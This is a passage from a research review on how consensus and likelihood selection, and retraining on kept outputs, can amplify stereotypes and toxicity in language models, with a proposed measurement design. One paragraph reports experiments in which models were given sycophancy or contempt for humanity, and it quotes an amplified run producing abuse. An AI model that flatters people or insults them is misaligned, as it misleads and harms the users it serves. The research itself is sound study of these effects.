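where $G$ is the update from correct rewards. With 30% flipped, the model learns 40% as fast but in the same direction. When they flipped the same share of rewards by a common rule, choosing the longest correct outputs and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed the right way. In five models, the errors of ordinary majority votes on mathematics behaved like the random flips. Even so, training with correct answers still produced the better model in the end.

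This helps explain the results on refusals. If refusals win votes because they end alike, training on the winning answers to different harmful requests pushes the model towards the same phrases. These effects add up, which would make refusals spread quickly, including to requests outside the training mix.

Stereotypes may behave more like refusals than like errors in arithmetic. A model's wrong answers to different arithmetic problems are usually mostly unrelated. But a model that tends to make doctors men and nurses women does so in story after story, and a majority vote would reward the same association each time. Larger batches would not average out this bias. No study seems to have run this kind of training on prompts that invite stereotypes, so this remains a prediction. Still, the reassuring results from mathematics may not carry over to stereotypes, even for a model whose wrong majority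 answers do no harm in mathematics.

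## Retraining on kept outputs over several generations

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. If they keep only some of that text, whatever the selection rule favoured becomes more common in the next model's candidate pools, where the rule can favour it again. Ordinary training, in which a model learns to imitate its training text, is enough to cause this, without the rewards used in test-time reinforcement learning. It can also happen by accident, when people post the outputs they like best and developers later collect them from the web.

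### Repeating the vote

Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to a yes-or-no question at rate $p_0$. Its developers run many five-sample majority votes, store the winning answers and train the next model on them. If each new model reproduces the stored rates exactly, then

$$p_{t+1} = W_5(p_t)$$

where $W_5$ is the formula for a single five-sample vote.

| Rate at the start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
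|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 49% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 38% |
| 51% | 52% | 54% | 57% | 62% |
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99.9% |

When a trait's frequency is near 50%, each vote almost doubles its distance from 50%. A trait at 49% falls by less than one percentage point in the first generation, too little for most tests to detect, but reaches 2% by the seventh. If a trait starts at 49% for one social group and 51% for another, the gap grows from 2 points to 96 over the same seven generations.

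Real training is less exact than the formula. A model that learns from a finite sample might end up at 51% instead of 49%, and later rounds would then raise that share instead of lowering it. Training on one prompt also changes the model's outputs on others, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Retraining without selection

Repeated training can change a model's bias even without selection, so a study of selection needs a control that repeats the training without selecting outputs. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment close to such a control. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, was trained on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. It then wrote the same number of synthetic biographies and was trained on those, and the cycle was repeated for five generations.

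In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in others it wrote a new biography after seeing three examples. Training either continued from the latest model or restarted from the same early model each generation, so that only the synthetic text carried over.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave each model real biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The table gives the root mean square of these differences in percentage points. Generation 0 is the model trained once on human text, and the last row shows the results of continuing to train on the same human text.

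| Training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings, latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written from examples, latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | – | – |

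Training on human text alone never raised the gap above its starting value, and the gap was 12.6 after a further round in generation 4. All four synthetic runs widened the gap by 2.7 to 4.3 points in their first generation, while accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points. This supports the study's main claim that bias can grow before a model's general abilities clearly decline.

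Results from the later generations are less consistent. In one run the gap returned almost to where it began, but by then MMLU accuracy had fallen from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The run with the widest gap ended slightly less stereotyped than it started on CrowS-Pairs, a test of preference between paired sentences. In that run, the male advantage changed steadily for some professions, growing from 20.5 points to 49.0 for attorneys. For physicians, it went from 15 to 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12, so part of the change in the totals is probably noise.

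Proskurina and colleagues do not describe discarding any of the synthetic biographies, and they list filtering and curation among the factors that might change their results. The experiment therefore tests repeated training on a model's own text without selection among finished outputs. It also measures how well a model recognises people's jobs, not how often its own biographies contain stereotypes.

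Even this control slightly favours common text, because the continued biographies were sampled at a temperature of 0.9. When a model chooses between two words, this temperature raises the odds to the power 1.11 in each generation. If every model copied its training data exactly, a word that started at 40% probability would fall to about 33% after five generations.

A lower temperature may explain much of an older result. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small model on logical expressions that all evaluated to "True", then trained each new model from scratch on 10,000 expressions from the previous one. About a fifth of the first model's expressions evaluated to "False". When the training data was all synthetic and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, these disappeared by the sixth generation, and by the 39th the model produced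 only one expression. Losing the "False" expressions was an improvement because they were errors, but a harmless minority answer could disappear in the same way.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that training successive models on their predecessors' text seldom amplifies a trait. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first gave models traits such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity. Of 270 runs with free-form documents, 12 showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One of the amplified runs produced abuse, including the line "You're just a waste of space".

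The two studies' results may differ because of their starting points. Roe and colleagues restarted each of these generations from a model without the added trait, so imperfect copying tended to weaken the trait. Qwen2.5-0.5B already performed differently on men and women before the first synthetic biography.

### Selecting for a fixed reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when people choose which outputs to keep. In their account, a model generates $K$ candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward, a number for how much people like output $x$. The next model learns only from the picks. If it learns their distribution exactly, then

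$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the first model's possible outputs. The average of $e^r$ rises for as long as outputs differ in reward. It approaches the maximum, and its variance shrinks to zero.

Suppose people choose between two replies at a time and are twice as likely to pick a formal one as an informal one, and each new model is trained on the replies they pick. If half of the first model's replies are formal, the share rises to 58%, 66% and 74% over three generations, and to 98% after ten. By then most pairs contain two formal replies, so selection has little effect.

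The loop does not remove differences that the reward ignores. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the first model produces some outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to that model's distribution restricted to those outputs. If 3% of the original formal replies were stereotyped and 1% of the informal ones were, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 3% as the loop converged to formal replies, even though nobody selected replies for being stereotyped.

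Ferbach and colleagues found an indirect effect of this kind in an experiment with images. They rewarded images according to how confidently a classifier could assign them to any of ten classes, such as airplanes or cats. The reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the mix of classes became steadily more uneven over ten rounds. The researchers compared this with a loop that mixed in real images, so the experiment does not show how uneven the classes would have become if they had kept images at random. The paper does not propose a remedy for bias amplification or establish how the amplification depends on what the curation rewards.

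### When agreement is the reward

The theorem assumes the reward for each output stays fixed, but an output's agreement with the pool changes whenever the model does. In a yes-or-no vote, the score for "yes" is its current share of the answers. Formal replies in the example above would take over from any starting share above zero, but a trait rewarded for agreement takes over only if it starts in the majority. Average agreement rises in either case, so we can't tell from it whether the winning answer is stereotyped.

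Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the reward change. They describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and people's tastes by a matching list $w$, and set the reward to the inner product $\langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle$. After each round, $w$ moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, because people come to like what they see.

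If $\beta$ is 1, tastes match the current outputs completely, and the reward is an output's average similarity to everything the model writes. Minimum Bayes risk selection uses the same score, but a reranker always picks the highest-scoring candidate, while people in this account only tend to pick it.

Wei and colleagues prove that when the retraining loop includes no real data, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually replaces all others. The proof assumes that this output already dominates and that preferences already favour it, so it does not predict which output would win from an evenly mixed pool. It also assumes that every other output has different features, so it does not cover outputs that the similarity score cannot tell apart.

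Their main experiment is closer to using a fixed reward than to selecting by agreement, because $\beta$ was only 0.01 and preferences hardly changed. When the initial preference was for airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image model's outputs rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats shifted the outputs towards cats.

### How real data limits the change

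Mixing human-written text into each round pulls the model back towards the rates in that text. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the training data comes from five-sample votes and the rest is real data in which the trait has rate $q$. The repeated vote becomes

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,q + \eta\,W_5(p_t)$$

If $q$ is 60% and half of the data is real, a trait that starts at 60% settles at about 75% instead of approaching 100%. If nine tenths of the data is real, it settles at 61%.

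If kept outputs make up less than 53% of the training data, the starting rate stops mattering, because each round shrinks the difference between loops that started at different rates. With a larger share of kept outputs, the starting rate can still determine where a loop settles. For example, if the real data is evenly split but 90% of the training data is outputs kept by vote, a loop that starts just below 50% settles at 5%, and one that starts just above 50% settles at 95%.

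Ferbach and colleagues give a limit that also applies to other selection rules. They show that when each kept output is chosen from $K$ candidates, the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if kept outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. The probability that a pool of $K$ candidates contains a trait is at most $K$ times the trait's rate, so keeping one candidate can multiply the rate by at most $K$. With pools of five and 10% kept outputs, a trait found in 1% of the real data could never exceed 1.8%, whether the rule selects for agreement, likelihood or anything else. This limit again assumes that each model copies its data exactly.

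Wei and colleagues' guarantee for changing tastes is much stricter. With the strength of preference used in their experiments, it holds only if curated outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the data. Their formula assumes the worst case at every step, and in practice the image classes stayed nearly even with 10% curated outputs.

The content of the real data also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four of the ten image classes above 8% each. When half of the data was real and spread evenly over the classes, the four ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. When they chose real images mainly to support those classes, all four stayed above 8% with only a third of the data real. Similarly, real text that contains a stereotype will help to preserve it.

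Small amounts of real data may only delay the loss of diversity. Briesch and colleagues tested a data set that grew each generation, in which a tenth of each addition was fresh real expressions. Diversity still fell, though much more slowly than with synthetic data alone.

### When curation backfires

Real data may not help enough if some of the selection works against what people want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a second group of users, who pick outputs by a different reward. The average reward for ordinary users still increases if the two rewards are positively correlated, but this is not guaranteed if they are negatively correlated, even when real data is added. The reward does not necessarily fall in that case, because the result only removes a lower limit on it.

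A consensus rule could act as the second group. On prompts where most outputs in the pool are stereotyped and users prefer the exceptions, agreement is negatively correlated with human preference, so the two criteria would conflict in a system that used both.

Different models can also undo each other's curation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image models partly on each other's outputs, with curation favouring warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. Raising the curated share of the first model's data from 50% to 60% improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. The same increase lowered its score in the setting where it relied most on the other model. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a pair settles into a stable state if both models train on enough real data, but a stable state can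 still be biased.

### Separating selection from recursion

The closest comparison in text is another experiment by Roe and colleagues. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Traits such as superstitious optimism increased reliably when each generation was trained from the previous one, and the replies usually remained coherent. The increase mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model.

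This suggests that a repeated preference can amplify a trait that imitation alone would leave unchanged. But the training method changed along with the preference, and favouring a newer model's replies is different from favouring the most typical reply in a pool. The experiment also measured personality traits and beliefs, not stereotypes about social groups.

*Fairness collapse* therefore provides evidence about recursion. The evidence about selection comes from theorems, image experiments and this test of preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, says it is still an open problem whether synthetic data hides bias or compounds it through feedback loops. No study seems to have compared stereotypes or toxicity between two runs of the same text loop, one with consensus selection and one with random selection. Researchers could adapt the biography experiment to do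 this by generating five continuations of each opening, then keeping the most typical one in one run and a random one in the other.

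## How to measure the effect directly

An experiment that requires no retraining could show whether selection amplifies toxic or biased text. Researchers would draw a pool of outputs for each prompt, score every output for toxicity or bias, and compare the outputs that each selection rule keeps with the full pool. Jinnai and colleagues had most of what this experiment needs in 2024, but they scored overall quality instead of toxicity.

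### One set of pools, several rules

The test has four steps:

1. Draw 100 candidates for each of at least 2,000 prompts, at a temperature of 1 and without top-k or top-p limits.
2. Score every candidate for toxicity and label the stereotyped ones, before anyone knows which candidates the rules will keep.
3. Apply every selection rule to the same pools.
4. For each prompt, subtract the average score of the pool from the score of the kept output, then average these differences over all prompts.

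With $P$ prompts, $N$ candidates per prompt and a score $t$, the result for one rule is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \left( t(\hat{y}_i) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} t(y_{ij}) \right)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the output kept for prompt $i$. A positive result is amplification.

The pool average is the right baseline because it is what a random pick scores on average. Suppose five candidates have toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. A random pick averages 0.20. A rule that picks the third candidate scores 0.05, which is 0.15 below the baseline. Since all the rules choose from the same candidates, no rule can score better just by getting a less toxic pool.

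| Rule | Output it keeps | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer, for prompts with short answers | The effect of agreement when answers match exactly |
| Minimum Bayes risk | The candidate most similar to the others on average | The effect of agreement in free text |
| Likelihood | The candidate with the highest probability | Whether probability and agreement favour different traits |
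| Length-matched pick | A random candidate about as long as the minimum Bayes risk choice | How much of the effect comes from length |
| Toxicity filter, then minimum Bayes risk | The most typical of the candidates that pass the filter | Whether a filter offsets the effect |

Researchers need to test the likelihood rule with both the total probability of a text and the average per token. Every extra token lowers the total, so choosing by it favours short replies. Choosing by the average largely removes that advantage. Researchers can also compare the outputs of greedy decoding and beam search with the same pool averages.

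For the length-matched pick, a program could choose at random among the five other candidates closest in length to the one that minimum Bayes risk selection kept. If these picks are as toxic as the kept outputs, the rule's tendency to keep outputs of a certain length explains the result.

The filter here removes individual candidates, not whole prompts. To isolate the effect of the consensus step, researchers should compare the final outputs with the average of the filtered pool. Suppose 4% of candidates are toxic before filtering and 1% afterwards, and the consensus rule then returns toxic text for 1.5% of prompts. The whole system has improved on the original pool, but the consensus step has made toxic text 50% more common than it was among the candidates that passed. When no candidate passes, the system has to return something else, such as a refusal, and researchers should count those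 cases separately.

Repeating the test with pools of 5, 25 and 100 candidates would show whether the effect grows with pool size, as it does in a simple vote. The smaller pools can be random subsets of the 100. The test should also compare similarity measures based on shared words (with and without a correction for length), embeddings and a trained metric. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would show whether the same rule affects them differently. The versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training would suit this comparison because they differ in few other ways.

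### Four measures

Mean toxicity is the average classifier score, while the toxic share is the proportion of outputs that score above a threshold, often 0.5. The two can move in opposite directions. If every output scores 0.40, the mean is 0.40 and none counts as toxic. If 90% of outputs score 0.30 and the other 10% score 0.90, the mean is lower, at 0.36, but 10% count as toxic.

Measuring the gap between groups requires paired prompts that are identical except for the group they name. Dhamala and colleagues used such pairs and averaged the absolute differences between related groups. For example, if three groups have rates of 4%, 6% and 9%, the differences are 2, 3 and 5 percentage points, and the average is 3.3.

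Absolute differences can make a gap seem to widen when it hasn't. They are never negative, so chance raises them on average, and it raises them more for the few kept outputs than for the many candidates. Suppose two groups have the same true rate of 5%, with 200 prompts each and 25 candidates per prompt. The expected gap from chance alone is about 1.7 points among the kept outputs and 0.3 points in the pools, so even a random pick would seem to widen the gap. To avoid this, researchers can pick at random from each pool thousands of times, calculate the gap each time, and compare the selection rule's gap with those results. For two groups, they can also keep the sign of the difference, so that chance errors cancel out on average.

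The stereotype share is the proportion of outputs that are stereotyped. People can label the outputs using a written definition, as long as they don't know which ones a selection rule kept. The test should also record each character's gender and occupation, because some patterns are visible only across multiple outputs.

The labelled outputs should come from the kind of task the system performs. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.91 on a decision-making task but 0.16 on a task about the plausibility of answers. On sentence completion, stereotypes appeared in 69% of responses about socioeconomic status and 55% of those about caste, compared with 42% for religion and 36% for race. Existing benchmarks cover race and religion most, so a test limited to those categories could miss the pools with the most stereotypes to amplify.

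### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25 outputs

The best-known prompts for toxicity come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The model is given the first half of a sentence from a web page and continues it. There are 100,000 sentences, a quarter from each of four ranges of toxicity, and about 22,000 of the openings are themselves toxic. Because the collection contains far more toxic material than ordinary web text, its results don't estimate how often users would see toxic replies, and researchers should report results for toxic and non-toxic openings separately.

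Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher. On non-toxic prompts, these were 0.51 and 48% for GPT-2, and 0.52 and 50% for GPT-3.

Both figures describe the worst output in the pool rather than the one a reader gets, so neither can measure the effect of selection. In the pool of five above, the maximum is 0.80 whichever candidate the rule keeps. The expected maximum also rises with the number of samples. For GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

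If the probability that at least one of 25 samples is toxic is 48%, voting could remove nearly all toxic outputs or none of them. If every prompt carried the same risk, 2.6% of samples would be toxic, and a two-way vote on toxicity would remove nearly all of them. If instead 48% of prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did, 48% of samples would be toxic and no vote could remove any. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports that even for prompts with low toxicity, at least one of 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic. This finding concerns the worst case and doesn't establish the typical rate.

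In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) scored outputs closer to those that selection would keep. They generated one greedy continuation for each of the 100,000 prompts, and the average toxicity score was 0.106 for the smallest LLaMA model and 0.128 for the largest. These scores were measured after selection by likelihood, and there are no scores for samples from the same models to compare them with. Earlier studies can't provide that baseline because, as Touvron and colleagues point out, they differ in sampling method, number of prompts and date of scoring.

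Combining the two designs would provide both halves of the comparison with a manageable amount of text. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a paper on reducing toxicity inside a model, used 5,000 of the prompts with 25 continuations each, or 125,000 short texts. Researchers who have stored samples like these could apply the selection rules without generating anything new. However, Gehman and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, *GLaM* a top-k of 40 and *Whispering Experts* a top-k of 50, so all three excluded some unlikely words. Two of the three also stopped after 20 tokens, so their samples can't show whether longer replies become abusive.

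Instruction-tuned models may produce too little toxic text on ordinary prompts to measure an effect, so a harder subset of prompts might help. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five untreated models wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of these prompts look harmless but end in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

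### CrowS-Pairs, a choice between two sentences

A common test of stereotyping already uses a form of likelihood selection. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 pairs of sentences collected from American crowdworkers. The sentences in each pair differ only in the group they mention, as in "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% means no overall preference.

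| Model | Year of result | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2020 | All | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2020 | All | 64.1 |
| ALBERT | 2020 | All | 67.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | All | 66.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 2023 | All | 67.2 |
| OPT 175B | 2023 | All | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2026 | Gender only | 55.6 |

The last score comes from Proskurina and colleagues. After they retrained this small model on synthetic biographies, its scores ranged from 55.6 to 62.2. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points with the 262 gender pairs that Nangia and colleagues collected, so many of those differences could be due to chance.

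Each CrowS-Pairs score shows which sentence likelihood selection would keep if its pool held only the two sentences in the pair. It doesn't show how often the model would produce each one, but that can be calculated from the same probabilities. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on detecting compliance risks in model training, scores a sentence for today's left-to-right models by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the stereotyped sentence gets −40.0 and the other −40.2, a model choosing between just these two in proportion to their probabilities would pick the stereotyped one 55% of the time, while likelihood selection would always pick it.

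Suppose a model gives the stereotyped sentence 55% of the pair's combined probability in 60 of 100 pairs, and 30% in the other 40. Sampling would return the stereotyped sentence 45% of the time, slightly favouring the less stereotyped ones. Always choosing the more probable sentence would return it 60% of the time, which is the model's CrowS-Pairs score. The 15-point difference is amplification by selection, and researchers could calculate it for any model whose token probabilities they can see.

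A sentence about John may be more likely than one about Shaniqua just because the name is more common. To reduce this effect, Nangia and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. They designed that calculation for models that fill in blanks, and knew of no practical equivalent for left-to-right models. Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens brings the effect back. That is a flaw in a measure of learned stereotypes, but not in this use of the test, because a likelihood rule also acts on the probability of the whole sentence, including the names.

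Other criticisms apply to any use of the test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in CrowS-Pairs and the similar StereoSet, and edits both before using them. Nangia and colleagues' own examples include a pair that contrasts mentally ill people with white people, though someone can be both. When crowdworkers checked a sample of the pairs, 80% counted as valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) questions the original scoring method because models' probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and compares the words that differ instead. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), the stereotypes are mainly American, and short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that depends on context.

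For open-ended text, the biggest limitation of CrowS-Pairs is that people wrote both sentences in each pair, and a model might never write either one. Two fixed sentences also can't show which of 25 stories agrees most with the rest. CrowS-Pairs can therefore test likelihood selection on a small scale, but not consensus selection.

### Errors in toxicity scores

Many researchers, including Gehman and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues, scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. A new test therefore needs a different classifier, preferably one that lets researchers keep using the same version.

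Updates to Perspective can change the scores it gives the same text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* after Jigsaw had updated the model without notice. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number scored as toxic fell by 49%. If researchers had scored a pool before the update and the kept outputs after it, selection would have appeared to halve toxicity.

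Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It would therefore miss abuse near the end of a long reply, which is a serious flaw when some selection rules prefer long replies.

Even a stable classifier makes mistakes, and they distort comparisons between rare traits. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts (its sensitivity, $s$) and 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate, $f$). If the true rate is $r$, the measured rate is

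$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of texts are toxic, it flags 2.8% of all texts (0.8% correctly and 1.98% wrongly), so 71% of the flagged texts are harmless. If selection tripled the true rate to 3%, the classifier would flag 4.3%, and the amount of toxic text would appear to have increased only about 1.6-fold.

The difference between the two rates is distorted less than their ratio. It shrinks only from 2 points to 1.56, because most of the false positives cancel out in the subtraction. If the error rates are known and are the same for the pool and the kept outputs, dividing the measured difference by $s - f$, here 0.78, gives the true difference.

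Estimating those error rates requires human labels on the outputs in question. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgements and found 88% agreement on text by people and 80% on text by GPT-2. They used 100 texts of each kind, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate of 2%, since 100 harmless texts would produce only about two false positives.

Mean toxicity is also hard to interpret, because a mean score of 0.10 may not mean that 10% of outputs are toxic. Gehman and colleagues interpreted a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a data set in which half of the texts were toxic. If they are right, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability in such data, but only about a 16% probability where 2% of texts are toxic.

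No replacement is ideal. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, rates swearing as toxic whatever the tone. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers define harm in the prompt, so the results depend on the exact prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them.

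The classifier that measures the results should also differ from the one in the toxicity filter. If the filter discards every candidate that scores above 0.5, the same classifier will find no outputs above 0.5 afterwards, even if some are toxic texts that it missed.

### Errors that depend on who the text is about

Classifiers make more errors on some groups' language than on others'. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective missed hate expressed without obvious slurs, and hate against marginalised groups more generally.

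These errors can make toxicity rates appear to differ between groups when they are the same. Suppose 1% of texts about each of two groups are toxic and the classifier catches 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts about one group and 6% about the other, the measured rates are 2.8% and 6.7%.

Selection can change the measured toxicity without changing the real amount. Suppose no candidate is toxic, but the classifier flags 10% of texts that name a group and 1% of texts that do not. If half of the candidates name the group, the pool's measured rate is 5.5%. If a consensus rule selects typical replies and 80% of them name the group, the measured rate rises to 8.2%. The rule would seem to amplify toxicity by 2.7 points, although the whole increase is classifier error. Subtracting the pool average doesn't remove this error, because the classifier's error rate differs between the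 pool and the selected outputs.

Dhamala and colleagues removed people's names from some of their texts before scoring them, so that the names wouldn't influence the result. Hiding group terms in the same way is a useful check, though it can also hide the target of real abuse. Having people label samples of flagged and unflagged texts for each group, from both the pools and the kept outputs, is more reliable. If the texts use a dialect, some labellers should speak it.

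### How many prompts the test needs

Each rule keeps one output per prompt, so the number of prompts limits precision, however many candidates each pool contains. With 2,000 prompts and a kept rate of 2%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2000}} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. The test could detect a rise from 2% to 3%, but a rise to 2.3% could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 19,600 prompts. Finding no significant change with 2,000 prompts would therefore be weak evidence of safety, since toxic replies might still have become a quarter more common.

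Measuring a gap between groups takes more data than measuring a single rate because the gap combines the errors of two rates. With 1,000 prompts per group and rates near 2%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 percentage points.

Drawing many random pools of 25 from each prompt's 100 candidates reduces the error from the random choice of pools, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Researchers can estimate the total error with a bootstrap, in which they draw whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the result, repeat this thousands of times and measure how much the result varies. Treating 50,000 candidates from 2,000 prompts as 50,000 independent observations would make the results look much more certain than they are.

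Five rules, three pool sizes, several similarity measures and two models give dozens of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about one in 20 would look significant even if selection had no effect. Researchers should therefore name the main comparison before they start. For the question Jain and colleagues left open, the main comparison would be between their word-based reranker and the pool average, with pools of 25.

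### Reading the results

| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Kept rate clearly above the pool average | Amplification |
| Kept rate clearly below the pool average | Suppression |
| Kept rate falls where the trait was rare in the pool and rises where it was common | Concentration in a few prompts |
| Length-matched pick differs from the pool average as much as the consensus choice does | The rule's preference for a certain length can explain the effect |
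| Toxicity falls for both groups, but more for one | Suppression of toxicity with a possible wider group gap |
| Result reverses with another similarity measure | The effect depends on what counts as agreement |

Researchers should sort the prompts by pool rate before comparing, because an overall average can hide an effect concentrated in some prompts. If 60% of the candidates for each of 100 prompts were toxic, a two-way vote among 25 candidates would raise the rate for those prompts by nearly 25 points. The standard error of their kept rate would be less than 4 points, so the increase would be clear. Sorting does not bias the comparison, because a random pick from any pool still averages exactly that pool's rate.
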